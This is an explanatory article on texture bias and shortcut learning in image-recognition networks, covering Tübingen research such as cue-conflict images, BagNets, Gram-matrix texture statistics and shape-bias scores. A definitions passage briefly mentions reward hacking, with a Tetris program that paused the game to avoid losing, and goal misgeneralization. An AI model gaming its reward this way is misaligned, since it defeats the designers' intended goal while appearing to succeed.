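# Texture bias and shortcut learning in Tübingen vision research

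## What are texture bias and shortcut learning, and who studied them in Tübingen?

Texture bias is the tendency of some image-recognition networks to identify objects by their surface pattern, where a person would use their shape. It is one case of shortcut learning, in which a system learns a rule that works on its training examples and similar ones, but isn't the rule its designers wanted and fails when the examples change. Vision researchers in Tübingen published their measurements of texture bias in 2018 and a general account of shortcut learning in 2020.

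The usual illustration of texture bias is a picture of a cat with elephant skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made it by merging a photograph of a tabby cat with a close-up of elephant skin, keeping the contours of the first and the cracked grey surface of the second. They gave all three pictures to ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. Its top label for the cat photograph was "tabby cat", at 71.1%. For the elephant skin it was "Indian elephant", at 81.4%, followed at a distance by "indri" (a kind of lemur) and "black swan". People call the merged picture a cat, but ResNet-50 gave it the same three labels as the elephant skin, in the same order, with "Indian elephant" at 63.9%.

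### Networks, ImageNet and two kinds of test

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a deep neural network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Pixel values go in at one end, each unit combines what it receives and passes the result on, and a score for each class of object comes out at the other end. Training sets the weights, starting from random values. The network labels a picture, a loss function measures how far off the label is, and an optimiser shifts the weights slightly to improve the next answer. This repeats many times over the whole dataset. The network resembles a brain only loosely, and Wichmann and Geirhos advise readers not to make much of the word "neural".

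A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters across the whole picture, so a patch of fur activates the same filter in a corner as in the centre. The first layers detect local features such as lines and edges. Researchers disagree about what the later layers do with these features.

ImageNet, long the standard dataset for training such networks, contains about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the classes are very specific, and more than a hundred are breeds of dog. ImageNet became famous in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet competition. On 50,000 photographs not used in its training, AlexNet's five best guesses left out the correct label only 16.4% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner, which was not a deep network. Deep networks won every year after that, and the competition ended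 in 2017 with the task more or less solved.

Those 50,000 photographs are an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, researchers create one by randomly splitting a single pool of data. An o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as sketches, noisy pictures, or a cat with an elephant's skin. The difference is crucial for studying texture because ordinary photographs of cats show both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. A network that relies on the fur and one that relies on the outline will both answer "cat", so testing them on more photographs of this kind cannot reveal which cue each network uses.

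Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur or skin. Whole objects can also form a texture if there are enough of them, as in a picture filled with bottles side by side. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. The border between texture and shape depends partly on scale. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia University, remarked in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that one can think of texture as shape at a fine scale.

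*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the two kinds of test to define a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on i.i.d. tests but fails on o.o.d. tests where the intended rule succeeds. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer. For example, people expect cats to be recognized by their shape, but the ImageNet labels don't specify this.

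A proxy is a feature or goal that coincides with the intended one in training but may differ from it later. Fur, for example, is a proxy for cats. Geirhos and colleagues also apply the word to whole datasets, where a good score on ImageNet is a proxy for the ability to recognise objects and is useful only as long as it reflects that ability. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent trained with correct feedback stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Reward hacking differs because the reward itself has a loophole, as when a Tetris-playing program paused the game so as never to lose.

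### The shape hypothesis and its rival

In the mid-2010s, most researchers would have expected a CNN to label the cat with elephant skin as a cat. They commonly thought that a CNN detects edges, combines them into parts such as wheels or car windows, and combines those parts into whole objects. Kriegeskorte wrote in a 2015 review that a network gains "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes" belonging to each category. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three of the founders of deep learning, similarly wrote in *Nature* that year that middle layers recognise parts of familiar objects and later layers detect objects as combinations of those parts. Geirhos and colleagues quote both passages and named this view the shape hypothesis.

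It was reasonable to believe that CNNs recognise objects by shape. Visualisations of what their higher layers respond to often showed object parts. In 2016 Jonas Kubilius, Stefania Bracci and Hans Op de Beeck compared people and networks in a series of experiments and concluded that CNNs implicitly learn shape representations like those of human perception. Samuel Ritter and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks, like children, give shape more weight than colour, though this leaves open whether they also give it more weight than texture. CNNs were also the best available predictors of activity in the ventral stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, and psychologists had known since the 1980s that people recognise objects mainly by shape.

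Much of the appeal, though, came from the assumption that because networks had matched human accuracy on photographs, they had done so in the same way as humans. Geirhos and colleagues later identified this inference from similar performance to similar strategy as a persistent source of error. Researchers on animal behaviour had learned to distrust it long before.

The rival view, which the 2018 paper called the texture hypothesis, is that "object textures are more important than global object shapes for CNN object recognition". This claim concerns relative weight, so it could be true of a network that makes some use of shape. It also leaves open whether the same network could learn to rely on shape if it were trained on different pictures. Some earlier findings had already suggested that texture mattered more. For example, standard networks performed poorly on sketches, which keep an object's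 shape but drop its texture. But nobody had tested both networks and people on the same pictures in which shape and texture conflicted.

### Two laboratories and a graduate student

Matthias Bethge, a computational neuroscientist, ran a group in Tübingen that worked on both brains and machine learning. In 2016, he, Leon Gatys and Alexander Ecker published neural style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. This technique produced the image of the cat with an elephant's skin.

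Felix Wichmann came from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception through controlled behavioural tests. A psychophysicist varies one property of a picture, such as its contrast, and records how often an observer answers correctly. Wichmann trained in experimental psychology at Oxford, where he wrote his doctoral thesis on contrast discrimination. According to the University of Tübingen's *Neural Information Processing* page, he then spent 2001 to 2007 at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, in Bernhard Schölkopf's Empirical Inference Department. He has held his Tübingen chair since 2011.

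Wieland Brendel, a physicist with a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Paris, joined Bethge's group as a postdoctoral researcher and became a team leader in 2018. Robert Geirhos was a graduate student in Bethge's and Wichmann's laboratories at the same time. He is first or joint first author of all but one paper in the main line of work.

Computer vision and psychology both try to explain how complex systems work. Researchers can inspect every weight in a CNN and every pixel it trained on, but they still struggle to explain what it does. Psychologists have spent more than a century learning to infer how a system works from its behaviour, without access to anything like a network's weights. Tübingen researchers took this approach to CNNs, treating the network as another observer in the experiment.

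Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, set out the procedure that most of the later experiments followed. The observer looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then sees a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise for another 200. The observer then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. A session of 1,280 pictures takes 47 minutes. The noise makes the comparison fairer by limiting, as far as possible, the feedback processing by which the brain goes back over a picture, since the networks tested passed each picture through their layers only once. The broad categories also make it fairer, because people asked to name an animal will say "dog" rather than "German shepherd". For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories.

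Few people took part, but each completed many trials. The 2017 experiments each had three to five observers, all students at the university and one an author of the paper, and together yielded 39,680 trials. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) defend this "small-N" design against the cheaper option of recruiting many people online. In the laboratory, they knew the viewing distance, had calibrated the monitor, controlled the timing to the millisecond and tested each observer's eyesight. Their defence is fair when the question is how human vision copes with a picture shown for a fifth of a second, but the design does mean that "people" in these papers are mostly young adults. The 97 observers in the texture study were aged 18 to 37, with a mean of 23.5.

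### The papers from 2017 to 2021

The work began with a June 2017 study in which Geirhos and colleagues compared students with three networks on pictures that had lost colour or contrast or gained noise and other distortions. They found that people did better in nearly every case. In August 2018, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation and 82,880 trials in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. The networks they trained on distorted pictures beat people on the distortion used in training but did very badly on others.

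The texture paper followed later in 2018 and was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in May 2019. Brendel and Bethge presested the only paper in the series without Geirhos at the same conference, *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). It introduced BagNet, a network that classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small patches without using their arrangement. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, cut from pictures of 224 by 224, BagNet's top five labels included the right one 87.6% of the time, so a network can do well on ImageNet without putting whole shapes together.

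*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, which measures how much two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Two systems can be equally accurate yet err on quite different images, which is evidence that they work differently.

The other paper, on shortcut learning, was written with Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. The texture paper had already suggested in its discussion that networks trained on ImageNet might be taking a "shortcut" through local textures. The 2020 paper developed this remark into a general thesis, with examples from medical scans, language models, hiring software, and laboratory rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze apart by sight but were in fact smelling the paint.

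The last paper of this run, from June 2021, defends the small-N design. It compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 out-of-distribution datasets and reported that the best models had caught up with people in accuracy on most of the datasets but still made different mistakes from people.

### Institutions, money and present posts

Most of the researchers were at the University of Tübingen, and several were also at its Centre for Integrative Neuroscience or the city's Max Planck institutes for Biological Cybernetics and for Intelligent Systems. The International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems supported Geirhos and his fellow student Claudio Michaelis. The German Research Foundation funded much of the rest, in part through a collaborative research centre called "Robust Vision". The German research ministry also provided funding through the Tübingen AI Center, as did IARPA,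 the research agency of the US intelligence services. Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council helped fund the shortcut paper.

Three of the four main authors are still in Tübingen. The Tübingen AI Center, which the university runs with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, lists Bethge as a director and as a member of the university. According to Falling Walls' 2025 profile, *Matthias Bethge*, he now works on agentic AI systems that keep learning. Brendel leads a group on robust machine learning at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, part of a European network of AI research institutions, and Wichmann still heads the university's Neural Information Processing group.

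Geirhos left for Google, and Google Research's *Robert Geirhos* page lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His doctoral work won the ELLIS network's 2023 PhD award, according to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen alumnus Robert Geirhos receives 2023 ELLIS PhD Award* (2023). Others in Tübingen have continued to compare people and networks. In March 2026, the university's *New article published in the Journal of Vision* (2026) announced a paper by Brendel, Wichmann and their doctoral student Thomas Klein on differences between human and machine behaviour that arise early in visual processing.

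## Why did the Tübingen researchers suspect that networks rely on texture?

Three sets of results made the texture hypothesis worth testing, although none of them directly compared the roles of texture and shape. Networks failed on degraded photographs that people could still recognise. A mathematical description of texture, computed from a network's responses, contained nearly all the information a classifier needs to identify an object. A network that uses only small image patches did well on ImageNet.

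### Degraded photographs

Participants in a Tübingen experiment sat in a dark chamber, chin on a rest, 123 centimetres from the monitor. Each trial showed a fixation square, then a picture about six and a half centimetres wide, then a patch of pink noise that covered the picture, and finally a response screen. Pink noise is a random pattern in which coarse blotches are stronger than fine grain, much as they are in natural scenes. The response screen had 16 icons representing five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, oven, knife, bottle and keyboard).

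The participant clicked on the best match, guessing if unsure, and could change the answer until time ran out. Geirhos and colleagues counted a missing click as an error, but clicks were missing in only 1.2% of trials in the 2017 study. Nobody saw the same picture twice within an experiment. Clicking at random would be correct 6.25% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues turned a network's 1,000 class probabilities into one of these answers by ignoring classes outside the 16 categories, adding up the probabilities within each category, and choosing the category with the largest total. Small probabilities for many dog breeds could therefore add up to the answer "dog".

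On undamaged colour photographs, the three networks of the 2017 study (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) did better than the students. Noise reversed this. The researchers turned the pictures grey, cut their contrast to 30% and then shifted the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The "width" of the noise is the largest possible shift in either direction, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A width of 0.1 barely troubled the students, but it cost each network more than half of its correct answers or close to it:

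| Observer | Correct without noise | Correct at noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

The results for contrast were less dramatic. At full contrast, the students, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between 91% and 94%, and AlexNet scored 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet got worse faster than the students did, but VGG-16 did about as well as the students. At 1% contrast it scored 17.5%, while the students and the other two networks were at chance. The 2018 study tested GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and the much deeper ResNet-152, and people did slightly better than the networks on low-contrast pictures.

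Filtering produced a larger gap, with people beating all three networks on both low-pass and high-pass pictures. A low-pass filter blurs a picture, removing fine detail and leaving the coarse layout. A high-pass filter subtracts the blurred version from the original, leaving edges and fine detail. These results don't single out texture as the cause. The networks' trouble with blur would fit a reliance on texture, since blur wipes out the cat's fur and keeps its rough outline, but the networks also fell behind on high-pass pictures, where much of the fine detail survives.

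The errors were more suggestive, because as the noise grew, the students' answers stayed spread over the 16 categories while each network came to give one answer for most pictures. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of pictures and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. The most frequent answer differed between networks and between kinds of distortion. It also didn't match how common the categories were in ImageNet, so the networks were not simply giving the most common category. Geirhos and colleagues guessed that the networks might treat the noise as part of the object and its texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. This was speculation near the end of a discussion section, and the experiment didn't test it, but it is an early appearance of the texture idea in the Tübingen comparisons of people and networks.

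The comparison could seem unfair, because people have spent their lives looking through rain, snow and fog, while the networks had seen almost nothing but clean photographs. The researchers had two replies to this objection.

The first approach was to use eidolons, computer-generated distortions that hardly anyone has seen before. They make the objects in a picture look smeared and displaced, much as objects do at the edge of vision. At an intermediate strength, the students still named 75.3% of the objects, while the networks named only 38.3%. Experience with this particular distortion is unlikely to explain the students' advantage.

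As a second reply, the researchers gave the networks the experience they lacked. In the 2018 study, they trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted pictures, one copy per distortion. Each copy beat people on its own distortion, so the architecture could cope with noise. But the copies did poorly whenever the type of noise changed. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to a person, yet a network trained on one scored close to chance on the other.

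Training on more kinds of distortion didn't help much either. The researchers trained one more network on every distortion in the set except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. The networks' accuracy on the noise they hadn't trained on was between 11% and 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network that had. Apparently they had learned to handle particular patterns of pixels rather than to find the object behind any kind of noise.

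That fits a system that depends on fine local statistics, because any noise disrupts those first. It also fits other explanations. One, raised in the 2018 paper, is that standard CNNs lack the brain's local gain control, which adjusts neural responses to nearby contrast. The distortion experiments showed that people and networks recognise objects differently, but they could not identify which cue the networks used.

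### A description of texture that discards arrangement

The Tübingen researchers also had a more specific reason to suspect texture, which came from work on generating images. In 1962, the vision researcher Béla Julesz had proposed that certain statistics of an image determine what texture a person sees in it. If so, a computer could produce endless new samples of a texture by making images with the same statistics, but researchers first had to find the right ones. The best set before 2015 was probably the one Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli had chosen by hand.

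Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, took the statistics from a network instead. They used VGG-19, a CNN already trained to recognise objects. Each layer of a CNN applies a set of filters at every position in the picture. Write F_ik for the response of filter i at position k. The Gram matrix of the layer then has one entry for each pair of filters:

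G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

The entry for filters i and j is the product of their responses at each position, summed over all positions. It is large if the two filters tend to respond strongly in the same places.

Suppose that one filter responds to orange and another to dark stripes, and that the picture has only four positions. The orange filter gives 2, 0, 1, 0 and the stripe filter gives 3, 0, 1, 1. The matrix entry for this pair is 2×3 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 7. Shuffling the positions, with both responses moved together, changes the order of the products but not their sum. The matrix records that orange and stripes occur together in this picture, but not where. A description of texture should do this, because a texture by definition has the same statistics everywhere.

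To synthesise a texture, Gatys and his co-authors started from an image of white noise and passed it through VGG-19. They measured how far the resulting Gram matrices were from those of the original texture, using the squared differences between entries, summed over several layers. Then they adjusted the pixels slightly to reduce that distance, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeated the process.

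When the researchers used only the first layer's Gram matrices, the result was little better than structureless noise. When they used layers up to the fourth pooling stage (pooling shrinks the feature maps by merging neighbouring responses), the synthetic textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, though the method sometimes failed on very regular man-made patterns such as brick walls. Synthesis failed with a randomly weighted VGG-19, so they concluded that trained filters were crucial. That conclusion was too broad, since *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) soon presented a method that needs no trained filters.

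The most important result for texture bias came from a side experiment. The researchers computed Gram matrices for the photographs in ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, which only weights its inputs and adds them, to name the object from these matrices alone. With matrices from the last pooling layer, the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses for 87.7% of test pictures, compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself. Discarding all information about where the features were had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

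Gatys and colleagues thought this was to be expected. An ImageNet network must label a picture "cat" wherever the cat appears in it, so the object's identity should be readable without information about position.

One reason for caution about this result is that the linear classifier was a new one. The result shows that orderless information is enough to name the object, but VGG-19's own final layers also receive information about position and might use it. Brendel and Bethge later came closer to testing this. They scrambled photographs with the texture synthesis method and gave them to VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-19. People find many of these texturised pictures very hard to recognise because the overall shapes are gone, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The method reproduces the network's own internal statistics, so these pictures are about as favourable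 to a VGG network as scrambled pictures can be. Even so, if VGG-16 had relied on the global arrangement, it should have failed on them.

The other reason is that an orderless representation isn't necessarily local. Filters in the late layers of VGG-19 respond to large regions of the picture, so a single filter could in principle respond to the whole outline of a cat. That response would survive in the Gram matrix even though the matrix discards positions. Ruling this out would require restricting the filters to small regions.

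### Style transfer

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) used the same mathematics to develop the technique behind the cat with elephant skin. The researchers noticed that a network's responses can describe a picture in two ways. The raw filter responses in a higher layer record which features occur where, so they preserve the objects and their layout. The Gram matrices preserve colours and local patterns but lose the layout. The researchers called the first description "content" and the second "style", and found that they could combine the content of one picture with the style of another.

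The procedure again starts from white noise and adjusts the pixels, this time to reduce a weighted sum of two distances:

L_total = α L_content + β L_style

L_content compares the network's raw responses to the generated image with its responses to a photograph, position by position. L_style compares the generated image's Gram matrices with those of a painting. In the best-known demonstration, the photograph showed the Neckarfront, the row of old houses along the river in Tübingen, and the paintings included van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and Munch's *The Scream*. In the *Starry Night* version, the houses keep their positions but are drawn in van Gogh's swirls.

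Usually no picture matches both descriptions perfectly, so the weights α and β set a compromise. Too much weight on style turns the houses into a texture, while too much on content leaves the painting's style barely visible. Researchers who use the technique in experiments therefore influence how visible each cue is when they choose the weights.

### Is it texture as people see it?

Gram matrices are still the standard of comparison in this field. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) describes the Gatys model as the current state of the art among parametric models, which define a texture by a fixed set of measurements. But recent evidence suggests that the Gatys model doesn't organise textures the way human vision does, even though it generates them well.

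In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 photographs of textures that human annotators had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven". They computed Gram matrices for each photograph with 12 CNNs and used an algorithm to group the matrices into 47 clusters by similarity. They measured how much information a photograph's cluster gave about its human-assigned class. A perfect match would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits, and the best network reached about 2.7 bits.

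They also checked whether the networks that best predict brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition do better at this. They found no sign of it (the correlation with the overall score was −0.13), but 12 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) showed 51 participants three grey textures at once for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick the odd one out. Some textures were photographs and others came from three synthesis methods, ranging from one that produces crude black-and-white pixel patterns to the Gatys method. People spotted the crude patterns easily but often confused the photographs with the better imitations. The researchers then looked at which kinds of texture each network represented similarly.

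The similarities in three vision transformers, a newer type of network that can relate any patch of a picture to any other, closely matched the human confusions. The similarities in VGG-19 did not correlate significantly with those confusions. But VGG-19 was the only CNN tested, and each correlation is based on only six pairs of texture types, so this is weak evidence for a general difference between CNNs and vision transformers.

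People also seem to use more than such statistics when they look at whole scenes. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* used VGG-19's texture features to synthesise images intended to look the same as natural scenes, but viewers could still tell the difference.

This doesn't undermine the classifier result, which concerns what a network can do with Gram matrices, not whether people would group textures the same way. But "texture" in the hypothesis means the local statistics that a CNN computes, which overlap only partly with what a person would call the texture of a surface.

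### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge avoided the problem of large regions by building a network that can use only small ones. They based it on an old technique called bag of features, which borrows from text analysis. A program can often identify a document's topic by counting its words and ignoring their order. Before deep learning, the best image classifiers counted small visual features in a similar way and reached up to 75% top-five accuracy on ImageNet.

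BagNet applies this idea with modern training. It is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters. In an ordinary CNN, each layer of wider filters combines neighbouring positions from the layer below, so deeper units respond to a larger region of the image. In BagNet this growth stops early, and even the highest units respond to a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels on each side, depending on the version.

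The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier converts these into a score for every ImageNet class, such as "tabby cat" or "flamingo". BagNet then averages each class's scores over all the patches and picks the class with the highest average. No later stage takes into account how the patches fit together, so if someone cut the picture up along the patches and rearranged them, the averages would stay the same.

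Geirhos and colleagues give the following accuracies for the three versions and for an ordinary ResNet-50. (Brendel and Bethge's own figures for the two larger patch sizes are slightly higher.)

| Network | Visible region | Share of the picture's area | Top-five accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% |
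| ResNet-50 | whole picture | 100% | 92.9% |

A network that processes a five-hundredth of the picture at a time, and ignores how the pieces fit together, puts the right label in its top five guesses 70% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Such networks did far worse on Stylized-ImageNet, where the pictures are repainted so that texture no longer helps identify the object.

Because BagNet's decision is an average over image patches, researchers can see exactly which patches produced it. For example, BagNet recognises the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch. It identifies book jackets mainly by their lettering and so confuses them with T-shirts that have text on them. It classified one photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the image included cucumber slices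 with apple-like green edges.

These examples also show that a small patch can contain more than texture. A flamingo's beak, an animal's eye and a finger are small shapes that fit into 33 by 33 pixels. BagNet-33 therefore shows that classifying ImageNet doesn't require *global* shape, which is a weaker claim than saying surface texture is enough. BagNet-9, the smallest version, is better evidence that texture is enough, since few recognisable parts fit into 9 by 9 pixels, but its accuracy is more than 20 points below ResNet-50's.

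### How closely do ordinary networks resemble BagNets?

BagNets might solve ImageNet in an odd way that no ordinary network uses. Brendel and Bethge made several comparisons to find out.

The researchers first compared the scores that BagNets and VGG-16 give to each class. The correlation with VGG-16 was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. As they acknowledged, this is only a first hint, because any two networks that are usually right will tend to agree. The same applies to their finding that BagNet-33 and ordinary networks have trouble with similar classes.

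A better test uses a peculiarity of adding up evidence. For BagNet, five loose wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than an actual bicycle with two, because it makes no difference to the value of a wheel whether there is a frame next to it. It follows that if one masks several parts of a picture that are far enough apart, the total loss of evidence equals the sum of the losses from masking each part alone. Writing ℓ(x) for the evidence in picture x and δ_i for the change that masks part i:

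ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ_i)]

In BagNet, masking several parts of a picture changes a class score by exactly the sum of the changes from masking each part alone, as long as the parts are more than a patch apart. This should not hold for a network whose output depends on whether the wheels and the frame belong together. Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each picture in evenly spaced squares, and correlated the change from masking all the squares together with the sum of the changes from masking them one at a time. For VGG-16 the two agreed well when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, so distant parts of the picture hardly interacted. They interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

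In their last comparison, Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks depend on the same patches as BagNet. They used BagNet's scores to choose 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about an eighth of the picture, and masked them. The average probability of the leading class fell to between 0.15 and 0.19 for VGG-16 and between 0.26 and 0.29 for ResNet-50, depending on which BagNet had chosen the squares. When the squares were chosen by four standard methods for finding the important parts of a picture, all with access to ResNet-50's inner workings, ResNet-50's probability stayed at 0.38 or more. BagNet was therefore better than those methods at finding the parts ResNet-50 relied on. But masking BagNet's choices lowered ResNet-152's probability only to between 0.37 and 0.39, which again suggests that deeper networks use larger structures.

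VGG-16 strongly resembles BagNets, but the resemblance weakens as networks improve. This makes it harder to generalise from BagNets to CNNs as a whole, and Brendel and Bethge claimed only that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part".

Geirhos and colleagues concluded from the Gram-matrix classifier and BagNets that ImageNet recognition "could, in principle, be achieved through texture recognition alone". This is a claim about the dataset. It explains why training on ImageNet wouldn't force a network to learn global shape, but a network might learn it anyway. ResNet-50 can use information from the whole cat, and its 6.5-point lead over BagNet-33 may come from the outline. Even on pictures that both networks classify correctly, ResNet-50 might be using shape where BagNet uses fur. To find out, the researchers needed pictures in which the fur and the outline belonged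 to different animals.

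## When shape and texture disagree, which do networks and people follow?

People nearly always follow the shape, but the standard networks of 2018 mostly followed the texture. Geirhos and colleagues found this with 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

### Making the pictures

The researchers started from 160 photographs of objects, ten for each of the 16 categories, and 48 photographs of textures, three for each category. They found most of the photographs by searching Google for an object's name plus "white background" or "texture". The white backgrounds gave better results in style transfer. The animal textures were typically skin or fur filling the frame, while the textures for manufactured objects often showed many copies side by side, such as clocks on sale in a shop.

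The researchers included a photograph in the set only if AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified it correctly, and they replaced any that failed. Otherwise, a network that didn't answer "elephant" when shown a cat covered in elephant skin may simply have been unable to recognise the skin. People played no part in this selection, but five people who saw the textures on their own also named almost all of them correctly, which suggests that the textures weren't recognisable only to networks.

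The researchers then used style transfer to merge photographs of objects with photographs of textures. The 160 object photographs and 48 texture photographs allow 7,680 pairs, too many for one person to view in a session. The researchers made five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape category and texture category, or 1,280 in total. The analysis excludes the 80 pictures in which the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle with a texture made of bicycles, leaving 1,200 in which shape and texture conflict.

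Ten people saw the whole set. They were told to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and were assured that "there is no right or wrong answer". Participants could earn up to €5 extra for accuracy in the tests that had a correct answer, but not for cue-conflict images, because a bonus there would have required the researchers to decide which cue was correct.

This was one of the study's nine experiments, which together had 97 participants and 48,560 trials. Each participant took part in only one experiment. Most of the trials (38,400) come from the three experiments that used the full set of cue-conflict images. Two of those three experiments were controls with different instructions.

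### Five tests without a conflict

Geirhos and colleagues also tested people and networks on five sets of simpler pictures, in which shape and texture did not conflict. These were the 160 object photographs in colour, the same photographs in greyscale, black silhouettes of the objects, line drawings made by an automatic edge detector, and the 48 textures.

People and networks recognised almost all the colour photographs and textures, which for the networks was guaranteed by the selection. They did equally well in greyscale, so colour mattered little. On silhouettes and edges, the networks fell far behind. In their 2020 paper on error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues list scores for ten people and for later software versions of the networks:

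| Observer | Silhouettes correct | Edges correct |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 75% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 14% |
| VGG-16 | 47% | 22% |
| AlexNet | 43% | 29% |

A line drawing differs from a photograph in much more than texture. It is almost entirely white, with thin black lines and no shading, and these networks were trained on photographs. A network might fail on a line drawing because it makes little use of shape, or because its filters have never had such input. The failure therefore doesn't show that networks can't recognise an object without its texture.

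ResNet-50's scores suggest that unfamiliar input affects its accuracy a good deal. Line drawings contain more information about shape than silhouettes, since they keep the contours inside the outline, so people found them easier. But ResNet-50 did almost four times better on the silhouettes. Missing texture can't explain that difference, because both kinds of image lack it.

Cue-conflict images largely avoid this problem because they contain both shape and texture, and the photographic texture covering them makes their statistics closer to those of the training images.

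### The shape-bias score

An answer to a cue-conflict image can match the shape, match the texture, or match neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one of the two:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Here N_shape is the number of shape answers and N_texture the number of texture answers. Texture bias is whatever remains up to 100%.

Suppose a network gives 110 shape answers, 390 texture answers and 780 answers that match neither, such as "bottle" for a picture that combines a cat with an elephant. Its shape bias is 110 / (110 + 390) = 22%. The calculation leaves out the 780 other answers, so this figure describes only 500 of 1,280 trials, or 39%.

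For this reason, the score should be reported with the share of all answers that match either cue. Geirhos and colleagues plotted this share next to their results. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, call it "cue accuracy". They point out that a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every picture it would otherwise have classified by texture. Later critics of the metric start from the same weakness. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

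Because the categories are evenly spread, a network can't appear to prefer texture just by guessing or by repeating a favourite answer, such as the "bottle" that networks fell back on in the noise experiments. Of the 1,200 conflicting pictures, 75 have the shape of a bottle and 75 have the texture of bottles. A network that answered "bottle" every time would therefore score exactly 50%, and one that guessed at random would score 50% on average. Favourite answers and guesses pull the score towards that middle value.

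### The results

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues found that people gave about 23 shape answers for every texture answer, while ResNet-50 gave 3.5 texture answers for every shape answer. All four networks favored texture, though AlexNet did so only slightly. A very deep network (ResNet-152), a very wide one (DenseNet-121) and a very compact one (SqueezeNet) also favored texture, as did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. The bias was therefore not limited to one architecture or to ImageNet.

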